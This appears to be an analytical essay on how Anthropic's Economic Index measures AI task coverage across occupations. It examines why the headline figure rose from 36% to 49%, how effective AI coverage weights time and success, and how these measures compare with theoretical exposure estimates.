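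None of this is conclusive, but a researcher could use the public data to calculate each occupation's coverage in the first sample, then check whether including or excluding the zeros gives 36%.

### Why a quarter

A quarter of tasks was one of several points that Handa and colleagues picked out on a curve, and it became the best known because they put it in the abstract. They did not argue that it was a meaningful threshold. The first report's headline figure would have been 57% with a threshold of a tenth of tasks, or 11% with a threshold of half. Smaller changes to the threshold also affect the figure. Linear interpolation between the published points suggests that about 43% of occupations had at least a fifth of their tasks covered, and about 31% had at least three tenths.

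Economic theory doesn't single out a quarter either. Massenkoff and McCrory asked how much coverage it should take before employment changes, and whether even 10% might be enough. They cited three studies that give different answers:

- Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2025) studied jobs in which every task has to go well for the result to be worth much. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such jobs, employment might change only once AI has reached all of the tasks to some degree.
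- Menaka Hampole and colleagues (2025) argued that higher average exposure reduces the demand for labor, but that this can be offset when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.
- David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) emphasized how much expertise the remaining tasks require.

If Gans and Goldfarb are right about most jobs, a quarter is much too low a threshold for predicting effects on employment, and even three quarters might be too low. The other two studies cast doubt on any threshold based on the number of covered tasks, because two occupations with 25% coverage can face very different prospects, depending on which tasks are covered and how AI use is spread among them.

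Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had no exposure, rather than choosing a fixed level of coverage. They assumed that any effects would reach the most exposed workers first. They added that a fixed level might become more helpful if AI advances quickly and coverage becomes high even in less exposed jobs.

A fixed threshold can show change over time, because the share of occupations above it can rise, while the most exposed quarter of workers is always a quarter of workers. But a single threshold shows only the occupations that cross it. If every occupation now at 25% of tasks rose to 75%, the headline figure would stay the same, even though Claude use would have spread to three times as many of their tasks. Detecting that change requires higher thresholds, such as half or three quarters of tasks. Anthropic updated the figure for a quarter of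 tasks in January 2026 but did not give new figures for the two higher thresholds alongside it.

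## Why the figure rose from 36% to 49%

The 36% comes from a single sample of a million conversations from one week of December 2024, but the 49% combines samples from several separate periods. Anthropic introduced the 49% in the January 2026 report with the words "combining across reports," and in a shorter post on the same day attributed it to "pooling data across reports." Tasks therefore had more periods in which to reach the minimum count for the 49%.

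A task covered in December 2024 still counts as covered in the pooled figure, even if nobody used Claude for it in November 2025. The pooled figure therefore can't fall unless the O*NET task list or the matching method changes.

Appel and colleagues found that some categories of tasks shrank as a share of Claude.ai conversations between the first report and August 2025. Management tasks fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, business and financial tasks from 5.9% to 3.1%, and architecture and engineering tasks from 4.7% to 2.5%. A management task that had 20 conversations in the first sample and shrank in line with its category would have had 12 in August, below the minimum of 15. A figure based only on the August sample would have left that task out, while a pooled figure keeps it and also adds tasks from growing categories such as education.

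### How pooling adds tasks when behavior stays the same

Pooling would raise coverage even if people used Claude in exactly the same way every week. Suppose a task comes up 12 times per million conversations on average. The number in any one sample varies by chance and roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. If λ is the expected count, the chance of reaching 15 is:

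*P(covered in one sample) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to 14*

For λ = 12 this is about 0.228, so the task would usually miss the minimum of 15. But by January 2026 Anthropic had four Claude.ai samples of a million conversations each, and the chance of reaching the minimum in at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.228)⁴, or about 0.64. The table gives the same calculation for other tasks. The calculation assumes no change in behavior and ignores the rule that the conversations must come from at least five accounts.

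| Expected conversations per million | Covered in one sample | Covered in at least one of four samples | Covered if the four counts are added first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.29 | over 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.23 | 0.64 | over 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.53 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.90 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The last column shows the result of pooling another way, by adding up a task's conversations from all four samples and then applying the minimum of 15. This has a much larger effect because 15 conversations in four million is fewer than four per million. A task that comes up five times per million would almost never be covered in a single sample, but would be covered nine times in ten if the counts were added.

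Anthropic does not state in its report which method it used or whether it combined all four samples. It probably counted a task as covered if the task reached the minimum in any one sample. Clio drops tasks below the minimum before researchers see the results, so adding the smaller counts would have required going back to the underlying conversations. In its next report, Anthropic also described tasks as having appeared "in at least one of our previous samples," which fits this method better.

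When Anthropic researchers Massenkoff and McCrory combined Claude.ai and API data for their own measure, they required at least 100 observations per task, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a study of how measurement choices affect estimates of AI exposure. That threshold is about 0.0025% of traffic, or 25 per million, which is stricter than the 15 per million used for the 36% figure.

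### How much extra coverage the rise required

Handa and colleagues found that 57% of occupations had Claude use in at least a tenth of their tasks, and 36% in at least a quarter. Linear interpolation between these figures gives a rough estimate that 49% had Claude use in at least 15.7% of their tasks. If the share of tasks with Claude use had then risen by about 9 percentage points in every occupation, the headline figure would have gone from 36% to 49%. For an occupation with 20 tasks, 9 points is about two more tasks.

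The rise could also have come from far fewer tasks. Only the occupations that crossed the threshold raised the figure, and they make up 13% of the total, or about 100 if there are around 800 occupations. Most of them needed only one or two more covered tasks, so 100 to 200 newly covered tasks could in principle have produced the whole increase if they had all been in those occupations.

Whether chance alone could supply enough new tasks depends on how many tasks sit just below the minimum. Anthropic reports that usage follows a power law, meaning that a few tasks are very common and a great many are rare, but gives no exact shape for the rare end. A simple version is:

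*number of tasks expected more than x times per million = C × x^(−a)*

Here C is a constant and a sets how quickly the number of tasks grows as they get rarer. If a is 1, halving x doubles the number of tasks. If a is 0.5, halving x raises it by about 41%. Combining this formula with the Poisson calculation gives the effect of pooling four samples with no change in behavior:

| Value of *a* | Extra tasks covered by pooling four samples | Headline figure, starting from 36% |
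|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 14% | about 40% |
| 1 | about 30% | about 44% |

The last column assumes that coverage rises by the same proportion in every occupation. On these assumptions, chance would explain between a third and three fifths of the increase. The true curve could lie outside this range, so the estimate mainly shows that the effect is too large to ignore.

The same formula gives another reason to doubt that Anthropic added the counts before applying the minimum. Adding them first would have doubled the number of covered tasks if *a* is 0.5 and quadrupled it if *a* is 1. Even a doubling would have raised the headline figure to about 53% with no change in how people used Claude.

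### The missing figure for November 2025

The 36% would best be compared with a single-sample figure for November 2025, which Anthropic did not give in the January report. The number of tasks it observed is a useful clue, though. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a paper on the theory of AI automation, used an early release of the Economic Index data in which conversations matched 3,364 task statements. Anthropic's count for November 2025 was just "over 3,000."

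These counts suggest that a week of conversations covered about as many tasks in November 2025 as near the start of the series, or possibly fewer. If coverage had grown in proportion across all occupations, a single sample would have needed about 59% more tasks, or roughly 5,300, to reach 49%. That is far more than the "over 3,000" reported for November, so the November sample alone would probably have given a figure much closer to 36% than to 49%.

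This inference could be wrong. The same number of tasks can bring more occupations to the one-quarter threshold if the tasks are spread more evenly, and an extra 100 to 200 tasks in the right occupations would be hard to notice in a rounded total. But a large increase in coverage within a single week would normally come with a visible rise in the number of tasks, and there is no sign of such a rise.

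*Who Uses AI?* (2026), a study of how the choice of AI platform affects measures of exposure, also found little change in breadth. It counted the occupational categories that appeared in each sample:

| Sample | Claude model | Occupational categories present | Share of conversations in the ten most common tasks | Published coverage figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | 981 | 21% | 36%, single sample |
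| February–March 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 999 | – | – |
| August 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 928 | 23% | – |
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 974 | 24% | 49%, pooled |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 964 | 19% | about 49%, pooled |

The number of categories went up and down without a trend. It is weaker evidence than the number of tasks, because a category can appear in every sample even when the number of its tasks that people bring to Claude changes a lot.

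### More capable models

Claude improved considerably between December 2024 and November 2025, and people may have started using it for work that earlier models did badly. There is some evidence that the mix of tasks varies with the model. Handa and colleagues compared two models available at the same time and found that people used Claude 3 Opus relatively more for creative writing and educational material, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet more for coding. However, users chose which model to use, so some of the difference may come from different kinds of users preferring each model.

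A better model doesn't raise task coverage directly, because a conversation counts whether or not Claude succeeds. It raises coverage only if it leads people to use Claude more for tasks that were previously too rare to count. If a more capable model leads programmers to hand over more of their coding, the coverage figure stays the same, because those tasks were already covered.

### New product features

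Appel and colleagues gave several examples of tasks whose share of conversations grew after Anthropic added features to Claude.ai. Anthropic released web search in March 2025, and the share of conversations about searching electronic sources and databases rose from 0.03% to 0.49%. After the Research mode came out in April, the share about internet-based and library research rose from 0.003% to 0.27%.

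These features changed how people used Claude, but the examples don't explain the rise in coverage. The research task started at 0.003% of a million conversations, which is about 30, or twice the minimum, so it was covered before the Research mode existed. The other examples started from higher shares. Some rarer tasks may have crossed the minimum because of a new feature, but Appel and colleagues did not identify any.

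Claude gained more features between August and November 2025, including file creation, memory that persists between conversations, and Skills, which let users customize how Claude carries out a workflow. File creation is the most plausible source of new coverage, because it made Claude more useful for producing spreadsheets and presentations. Anthropic suggested that these features might have made people's use of Claude more collaborative, but did not connect them to the coverage figure.

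### More varied users

New kinds of users can bring new tasks. Appel and colleagues noted that Claude's consumer base had broadened by August 2025. Educational tasks grew from 9% of conversations in the first report to 15% in November. If many new users were teachers and students, rare tasks in teaching occupations would have been more likely to reach the minimum.

The overall mix changed less than this suggests. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 37% of conversations to 34%, which raised the share of all other tasks by about 5%. One of those other tasks that previously came up 14 times per million conversations would on average come up 14.7 times. The ten most common tasks took a slightly larger share of conversations in November than in the first sample, although more varied use would normally reduce that share. The top-ten share is a poor measure of how use is distributed among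 rare tasks, so use may still have spread somewhat among them.

### A different classifier

Anthropic also changed the model that sorts the conversations, from Sonnet 4 for the August data to Sonnet 4.5 for November. It described the effects of such changes as "modest," based on a published test in which Appel and colleagues sorted the August conversations again with the older Sonnet 3.7. The share classified as automation was 45% with Sonnet 3.7 and 49% with Sonnet 4.

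A four-point difference is modest for a question with a handful of possible answers. Matching conversations to tasks leaves far more room for disagreement, and Appel and colleagues did not report how many conversations moved to a different task when the classifier changed.

Their figures hint that a change of classifier can shift conversations between similar statements. O*NET has two nearly identical statements about modifying existing software to correct errors. By August 2025, one had risen from 2.5% of conversations to 3.8%, while the other had fallen from 4.8% to 2.7%. Users are unlikely to have switched from one task to the other, so the new classifier probably assigned similar conversations differently, though Appel and colleagues did not test this.

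Both statements are common enough to stay covered either way, but the same shift between two rare statements would raise the pooled figure. Suppose 20 conversations in every sample fit two rare statements equally well, and the old classifier assigns all 20 to one statement while the new classifier assigns all 20 to the other. A single-sample figure would always count one covered task, but the pooled figure would count two, even though people were using Claude in the same way. Apart from pooling itself, this is the possible cause that most needs checking, because each new classifier can add tasks to the pool but can't remove them.

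### Different weeks of the year

The samples also come from different seasons, and some work is seasonal. Anthropic found in its June 2026 report that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A rare task for tax preparers might reach the minimum only in a sample from that week.

The samples behind the 49% came from December, late winter, August and November, but not April. These periods differ in school terms, holidays and business deadlines, and pooling them counts each task at the level of its busiest sampled period. This makes pooled samples better than a single week for measuring whether people ever use Claude for a task. But it is a problem for comparing the 49% with the 36%, which came from one week in December and could not include use from other times of year.

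### What the public data can separate

A researcher could measure the effect of pooling because Anthropic (2025) publishes the data for each report as a separate release. They could count the tasks in the November sample, link them to occupations and calculate a figure for that sample alone. Repeating this for the other samples would produce a series that can fall as well as rise. Adding the samples one at a time would then show how much of the 13-point increase comes from pooling.

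The work is slightly awkward because the first two releases use a different layout from the later ones, and users have to write their own code to join them, according to Coverdale's *Access the 'Anthropic Economic Index' Dataset*, a guide to software for downloading the data. The March 2025 release includes the file of O*NET task statements. An experienced analyst could do the work quickly, and it would settle the largest uncertainty about the 49%.

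The other causes are much harder to separate. To isolate any effect of the classifier, Anthropic would have to sort the same conversations with two classifiers and compare the task lists, which outside researchers can't do without the conversations. Models, features and users all changed between samples, so a new task in the November data could be due to any of them. Anthropic could narrow down the cause by following the same accounts over time, or by comparing people who had access to a feature with people who didn't. The published task counts don't allow either comparison.

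Pooling is probably the largest reason for the rise. The number of tasks per sample hardly changed, and chance alone could account for a good part of the 13 points, even without any effect from seasons or classifiers. Claude use may also have spread to new occupations during 2025, but the increase from 36% to 49% doesn't measure how far.

### The February 2026 sample

The next report allows a partial test, because Claude.ai use had become more varied by February 2026. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%, which left about 50,000 more conversations in the sample for other tasks. If the coverage figure depended on how varied use was, the figure should have risen.

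The figure stayed at about 49%. Anthropic charted this "cumulative estimate" in the report's appendix and wrote that it had "barely changed." Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, and far fewer tasks were new than in the previous report.

One explanation is that few new tasks remain for the method to find. Each additional sample adds fewer tasks than the one before, because the tasks that are easiest to detect have already been counted. In the illustration above, a fifth sample would raise the headline figure by a percentage point or less, which is consistent with what Anthropic found. If this explanation is right, the flat figure would be weak evidence of whether people's use of Claude had changed.

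The sharp drop in new tasks is harder to explain by chance. If a is 1, the fifth sample should add about 80% as many new tasks as the fourth, but Anthropic reported "many fewer." Something else probably added tasks in November but not in February. File creation is one candidate. Another is the switch to Sonnet 4.5 as classifier, because a new classifier adds a batch of tasks when first used and few in later samples. Seasonal differences could also have contributed, since the pool already contained a late-winter sample.

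A second explanation is that chat is nearing the limit of the tasks it can be used for. Many of the remaining tasks involve physical work, equipment or being in a particular place, and some coding work is moving to the API, which the figure leaves out. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compared public usage data with the range of work in the US economy and concluded that current usage data "of all types" does not cover the full diversity of that work. Gaps in coverage are therefore common to this kind of data, and more samples from the same product may not fill them.

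The figure could probably still rise above 49%. Of all occupations, 57% started with at least a tenth of their tasks covered, so the figure could rise about eight more points before it depended on occupations that started with almost no coverage. Those occupations would have a much harder time reaching a quarter. One with 20 tasks and only one covered, for example, would need four more.

The third possibility is a real plateau, in which Claude use stopped spreading to new kinds of work. The February data give this some support. New users broadened the mix of conversations, but much of the added variety came from casual personal use, which mostly matched occupational tasks that were already covered. The average US wage for the tasks people brought to Claude.ai also fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90.

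Other results suggest that coverage could grow again. Management tasks grew from 3% of Claude.ai conversations to 5%, partly through analytical work such as preparing investment memos. People who had signed up at least six months earlier also spread their use a little more widely than newer users, with 20.7% of their conversations in the ten most common tasks compared with 22.2%. If people find more uses for Claude as they gain experience, newer users could raise coverage as they stay on. Anthropic cautions that long-standing users may differ from newcomers for other reasons, since many early adopters were technical and those who found Claude unhelpful may have left.

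The coverage figure also doesn't measure growth in the number of users. Anthropic samples a million conversations regardless of how many take place, so a task that makes up ten in every million stays at about ten in the sample even if total use doubles. As more people signed up, many more may have used Claude for work in occupations that were already counted. A plateau in coverage would mean only that the mix of tasks had stopped widening.

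Saturation of the method is the most convincing of the three explanations, because it would hold down the pooled figure whatever else was happening. The limits of chat probably contributed. A real plateau is possible, but three months is a short time and a pooled figure is a poor way to detect one. Single-sample figures for November and February would be a better test. With 50,000 more conversations outside the ten most common tasks, February's single-sample figure might well be higher than November's, even though the pooled figure did not change.

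### Continuous sampling since June 2026

Anthropic introduced daily sampling in its June 2026 report. This partly solves the problem of seasonal variation, because a tax deadline or an exam period no longer has to fall in the one sampled week to appear in the data.

Anthropic's newer monthly data make the old coverage figures harder to continue. A month may contain more than a million conversations, which would push coverage up unless Anthropic raised the minimum number of conversations per task in proportion. The data also combine chat with Cowork, where people may bring work that they would not have tried in ordinary chat. A coverage figure from these data could therefore differ from both the 36% and the 49% even if people's habits had not changed. For a comparable figure, Anthropic would need to draw a million chat conversations from a single week and apply the original minimum.

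The main text of the June report does not update the 49%. As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic's online dashboard for the Economic Index listed June 26 as its last update. The figure of about 49% from the February 2026 sample appears to be the most recent.

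## What changes when time and success are counted

Task coverage does not account for how long a task takes or whether Claude succeeds at it. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic also proposed effective AI coverage, which accounts for both by measuring the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully.

For each task in an occupation, Anthropic multiplies Claude's success rate by the share of working time that the task takes up. It then adds up the results:

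*effective AI coverage = Σ (success rate on task i × share of working time spent on task i)*

A task that people don't bring to Claude adds nothing to the sum.

Two invented occupations with ten tasks each show how different the two kinds of coverage can be. A subtitle writer spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week writing subtitles, the only one of the ten tasks that people bring to Claude. A boat inspector spends 30 hours a week on two tasks, examining hulls and traveling between harbors. The inspector's other eight tasks are paperwork, and people bring all eight to Claude.

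| | Subtitle writer | Boat inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Covered tasks | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Task coverage | 10% | 80% |
| Time spent on covered tasks | 30 of 40 hours (75%) | 10 of 40 hours (25%) |
| Claude's success rate on those tasks | 80% | 70% |
| Effective AI coverage | 60% | 17.5% |

Boat inspectors would count toward the 49% and subtitle writers would not, even though Claude could do more than three times as much of a subtitle writer's week as of a boat inspector's.

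### Success, as judged by Claude

The success rates come from a classifier in which Claude reads a conversation and answers yes or no on whether the task was completed successfully. Anthropic tried several versions of the question, and a simple one agreed with a human researcher's ratings better than a more detailed one. Anthropic also tested having Claude reason in writing before answering, but this helped substantially with only three other questions, on time and autonomy, so Claude answers the success question directly.

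Anthropic describes the answers as directionally accurate, which is enough to rank tasks by how well Claude does them. But effective coverage is calculated from the success rates themselves, so their actual values matter too. If Claude reported success in 67% of conversations and the true rate were 50%, effective coverage would be about a third too high in a typical occupation, even if the tasks were ranked perfectly.

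Claude's judgments may be too generous because it sees only the conversation. A program that crashes the next day looks like a success unless the user returns to the same chat to complain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, used a stricter definition that required verifiable evidence of success on coding tasks. Ordinary chats often contain no such evidence. Claude could also be too harsh, for example by marking down a conversation that the user left early because they already had what they needed.

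Success also depends on the user. In the February 2026 sample, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and 4 points after also controlling for model, country and type of use. An occupation's effective coverage should ideally use the success rates of people who work in it, but the actual rates are averages over everyone whose conversation matched the task, including students and people with personal requests.

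Chance also affects the measured success rates of rare tasks. A task needs only 15 conversations to count as covered. If Claude's true success rate on a task is 67%, the rate in 15 conversations could easily be anywhere from about 45% to 90%. The error matters most for occupations where one task takes up most of the day, because there are few other tasks to average it out.

### Hours estimated by Claude

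The hours come from an earlier study, Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). The researchers gave Claude the name of an occupation and its full list of tasks, and Claude estimated how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each task. The researchers then rescaled the estimates to add up to a whole week. Claude estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analyzing and rewriting programs.

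Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates in two ways, but both tests covered only how long a single piece of work takes. In one, Claude estimated the length of the work in 1,800 conversations under differently worded prompts. The estimates were consistent across prompts, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, but this doesn't show that they were accurate.

The other test compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is a good result given that Claude saw only a title and a description, while the developers knew the code. Claude was further behind on another measure that accounts for the size of the differences, at 0.46 against 0.67. It also produced some extreme outliers, putting some programming tasks at years of human work, according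 to a footnote in the PDF of *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*.

Neither test shows whether Claude can accurately estimate how a microbiologist or a teacher divides up the week. Anthropic acknowledges these time allocations are approximate.

In the software test, Claude overestimated how long short tasks took and underestimated how long long tasks took. If it does the same with weekly hours, it makes the time spent on different tasks in an occupation look more equal than it is. Effective coverage would then be too low for an occupation with one dominant task that Claude does well, and too high for one with a dominant task that Claude can't do.

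### Frequency reported by workers

Anthropic adjusts the hours by how often the task occurs, using O*NET's survey of workers. The survey is the only one of the three inputs that comes from people who do the work. Its main weakness is that it describes an average worker, which hides differences within an occupation. As Anthropic noted in June 2026, not everybody does every task in their occupation. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users about the share of their tasks that AI could do entirely on its own, the estimates were about 10 percentage points lower among people with at least 15 years of experience than among people in their first year of work.

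Multiplying the hours by frequency may also count frequency twice. Claude's estimates are in hours per week, so a task that workers do every day already gets more hours than one they do once a month. If a worker spends 30 hours a week on a daily task and 10 hours on a weekly one, the correct shares are 75% and 25%. Multiplying the hours by five for the daily task and by one for the weekly task changes the shares to 94% and 6%.

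It is unclear whether Anthropic counted frequency twice. Its shorter post on the report says that it weighted success by how often workers do a task and how long the task takes. That would be correct if "how long" meant the time per occasion, but the prompt published with the earlier study is for estimating weekly totals. Anthropic may have used a different estimate for the January report. If it did count frequency twice, this would exaggerate the importance of frequent tasks, which are the reason several occupations highlighted in the report have high effective coverage. Publishing each task's weight would show whether the error occurred.

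### Occupations that move up

Data entry keyers are the clearest example of an occupation that scores higher under the new measure. Only two of their nine tasks are covered, yet Anthropic found that their effective coverage is among the highest of all occupations, because Claude has a high success rate on the data entry that takes up most of their workday. If all nine tasks took equal time, their effective coverage could not exceed 22% even if Claude never failed, so the high ranking depends on the time weights.

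Medical transcriptionists and radiologists move up for the same reason. Radiologists' two biggest tasks are interpreting diagnostic images and writing reports on them, and Claude has high success rates on both. Radiologists have low task coverage because many of their other O*NET tasks are hands-on or administrative.

The result for radiologists deserves more caution than the one for data entry keyers. Some of the radiology conversations probably come from patients trying to understand their own scans, and their questions may be much easier than the cases a radiologist sees in a day. Claude also has difficulty judging whether an interpretation succeeded, because the correct diagnosis may not appear in the conversation.

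Even a correct interpretation of a diagnostic image may not save much time. In the 2025 productivity study, Anthropic estimated that Claude cut the time for checking these images by only 20%, compared with 81% for the median task. It suggested that experts can already check them quickly. Effective coverage counts all the time a worker spends on a task, multiplied by the success rate, regardless of how much of that time Claude would save.

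### Occupations that move down

Microbiologists are the clearest example of an occupation whose coverage falls when time is counted. People use Claude for half of microbiologists' tasks, well above the 25% line, but Anthropic found that the other half includes the most time-consuming work, which is hands-on research with specialized laboratory equipment.

Anthropic also names teachers and software developers as less affected than their task coverage suggests. For teachers, this is probably because they spend much of their week in a classroom, while Claude can help with planning lessons and grading work. The productivity study found that Claude helped with planning lessons and activities but not with enforcing classroom rules or running extracurricular clubs.

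Software developers are a more surprising case, since coding is the most common use of Claude. A lower success rate probably explains part of this. In November 2025 Claude judged that it had succeeded in 61% of software development conversations, compared with 78% of those about managing personal life. The productivity study also found no meaningful use of Claude for some of developers' tasks, such as coordinating system installations and supervising other technologists. Developers' effective coverage could still be higher than that of most occupations, even if it is well below their task coverage.

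### Why high task coverage rarely means high effective coverage

Anthropic compared task coverage with effective coverage for each occupation. In occupations with nearly all tasks covered, effective coverage is mostly lower than task coverage. Anthropic says this may be because Claude fails at important covered tasks, or because the few uncovered tasks take up the most time.

Both can happen, but the formula alone would produce most of this pattern. Effective coverage can be written as a product:

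*effective AI coverage = share of time spent on covered tasks × Claude's average success rate on them*

Claude's overall success rate on Claude.ai was 67%. If that rate applied to every task, effective coverage could not exceed 67%, even for an occupation with every task covered. The table shows how much of the working week the covered tasks would need to fill for an occupation to reach the diagonal line.

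| Task coverage | Share of time needed to reach the line |
|---|---|
| 22% | 33% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 67% | 100% |
| 90% | 134%, which is impossible |

An occupation with 90% task coverage could reach the line only if Claude succeeded at least 90% of the time, but one with 22% coverage, like data entry keyers, needs only one fairly large task that Claude does well. An occupation's position relative to the line is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of whether Claude does the important parts of the job. Comparing occupations with similar task coverage is more informative.

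Anthropic did not report how many occupations have an effective coverage of at least a quarter, but the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate. If covered tasks take an average amount of time and Claude succeeds at 67% of them, an occupation needs about 37% of its tasks covered to reach an effective coverage of a quarter. Interpolating between the figures in the first report suggests that about 24% of occupations had that much task coverage, compared with the 36% that had at least a quarter of their tasks covered. The true number would differ because some occupations, like data entry keyers, would qualify despite low task coverage. A similar estimate isn't possible for the 49% figure because Anthropic did not publish the rest of that distribution.

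The two measures may also draw on different data. The 49% figure combines several samples, but Anthropic first measured success in the November 2025 sample. A task that reached the minimum count only in an earlier sample would have no success rate, and Anthropic does not explain how it treated such tasks.

### People choose which tasks to bring

Claude's success rate was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API. Anthropic suggests that conversation helps, because a user can clarify a request or correct a mistake, while each API record contains a single request and reply. Some of those records also come from the middle of a longer exchange, which probably makes success harder to judge. Effective coverage uses only the Claude.ai data, so it relies on the higher rate.

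Neither rate shows how Claude would do on all the work in an occupation, because people are likely to bring Claude the work they expect to go well. Suppose an accountant brings Claude 30% of their reports, and Claude succeeds at 80% of them. The other 70% depend on client conversations and records that Claude can't see, and it would succeed at only 40% of those reports. Claude's success rate across all the reports would be 52%, but the measured rate would be 80%, and the formula would apply that 80% to all the hours the accountant spends on reports.

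Estimates of the task length a model can handle can vary widely with the setting. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, gives models a fixed set of software tasks and estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the November sample, was about two hours. From its own data, Anthropic estimated 3.5 hours for the API and, by extending a trend line, about 19 hours for Claude.ai.

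Selection is only one reason for this gap. Users on Claude.ai can break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way. This is a real advantage, and workers would have it too. The tasks also differ, and Claude estimated the human working times in Anthropic's data. The 19-hour figure therefore doesn't measure what Claude can do unaided.

Selection could also make the success rate too low. A programmer might fix easy bugs without help and bring Claude only the difficult ones. Anthropic found that people on Claude.ai were more likely than API users to bring tasks they could not have completed alone. But for most occupations, selection seems more likely to make the rate too high, because much of the work depends on context that is tedious or impossible to put into a chat.

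### Better models since November 2025

METR estimated about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just after the November sample, compared with two for Sonnet 4.5. Much stronger models have followed, and Anthropic has had Claude work largely autonomously for 11 days to write a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The success rates used to calculate effective coverage are therefore almost certainly too low for the same tasks today.

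A new round of data might not show the improvement, though. As Anthropic points out, people may give a better model harder versions of the same tasks. A programmer who used to ask for a single function might now ask for a whole application, and both could match the same O*NET statement. The success rate could stay at 67% while Claude did far more of the work. To measure progress, Anthropic would need to give each new model the same set of tasks from each occupation.

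Higher success rates would also raise effective coverage much more in some occupations than in others. Data entry keyers already spend most of their time on a covered task, so almost every gain in reliability adds to their effective coverage. Even perfect success on the covered half of microbiologists' tasks would leave out the laboratory work that takes up most of their time.

### Successful conversations and time saved

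Effective coverage counts a task as done when Claude succeeds, but it doesn't subtract the time somebody usually has to spend checking the result. That time could be considerable. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. This is an extreme case, because Anthropic's staff use AI far more heavily than most workers.

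When Anthropic multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate, its estimate of extra productivity growth fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 with Claude.ai data and 1.0 with API data. The estimate fell further if the tasks in a job depend on one another, because the tasks Claude doesn't speed up then hold back the rest. Under one assumption about the strength of that dependence, it was 0.8 points with Claude.ai data and 0.6 with API data.

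Conversations with Claude also reflect a worker's day much more closely for some tasks than for others. Anthropic thinks AI probably replaces manual work for data entry clerks. It suggested using API data to identify which tasks businesses have built into their regular operations. Its March 2026 measure, observed exposure, gives more weight to automated use.

Anthropic is less sure about conversations that match a teacher's task of giving lectures. If a college teacher lectures for eight hours of a 40-hour week, and Claude succeeds in 75% of the conversations matched to that task, lecturing adds 15 percentage points to the occupation's effective coverage. But those conversations could all come from students asking Claude to explain a topic, in which case the teacher would still have eight hours of lectures to give.

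## How other measures of AI use in jobs compare

The 49% figure is one of several attempts to measure how much AI matters for each occupation. Most of the others also start from O*NET's lists of tasks, but they give very different numbers because some researchers count tasks that AI could speed up even if nobody uses it for them, some count mainly use at work, and some ask workers directly.

### Theoretical exposure

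Theoretical exposure ignores use altogether. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for each O*NET task without lowering the quality. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Each task gets one of three scores:

- 1 if a language model could halve the time by itself
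- 0.5 if it could do so only with extra software, which may not exist yet
- 0 if it could not halve the time either way

An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, with tasks that O*NET labels as core counting double. An occupation with 20 core tasks would have an exposure of 10% if two of them scored 1, or if four scored 0.5.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers are in occupations with an exposure of at least 10%, and 19% are in occupations with at least 50%. The results depend heavily on how much credit a task gets if it needs extra software. Their human raters' scores give these results:

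| Score for tasks that need extra software | Average score of all tasks | Workers in occupations with at least 50% exposure | Occupations with at least 50% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 19% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 49% | 47.3% |

Handa and colleagues suggested that use might be moving toward this 80%. Their own figure of 57% counts occupations, so how close use was to 80% depends on how many workers the other 43% of occupations employed. If they employed only a fifth of workers, use would already have matched the prediction, and if they employed half, it would have been 30 percentage points behind. Eloundou and colleagues didn't say when they expected use to become this widespread, so a lower figure in 2024 wouldn't show that they were wrong.

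The table's last column allows a fairer comparison, because it counts occupations and gives every task equal weight, as task coverage does. In the first report, 11% of occupations had Claude use in at least half of their tasks, well below the 21.6% in the middle row but almost five times the 2.3% for a language model without extra software.

Coverage can be higher than theoretical exposure because a covered task doesn't need to save anyone time. *Who Counts as Exposed?* found many such tasks when it compared its own capability ratings with Claude use. One version of its index rated 24% of the 1,288 tasks with substantial Claude use at work as having no meaningful exposure. Most of these tasks involved some drafting or documentation, but other work took up most of the time.

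Theoretical exposure is higher than coverage where AI could do a task but people don't use it. For example, authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies has a theoretical score of 1, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it. They suggested that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks can slow adoption. Handa and colleagues also found less use in health care than Eloundou and colleagues had predicted, but noticeably more in science.

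The ratings are uncertain. Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate the tasks, and the two gave the same score only about 66% of the time. The human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that good ratings would require people who do the jobs or know them in depth.

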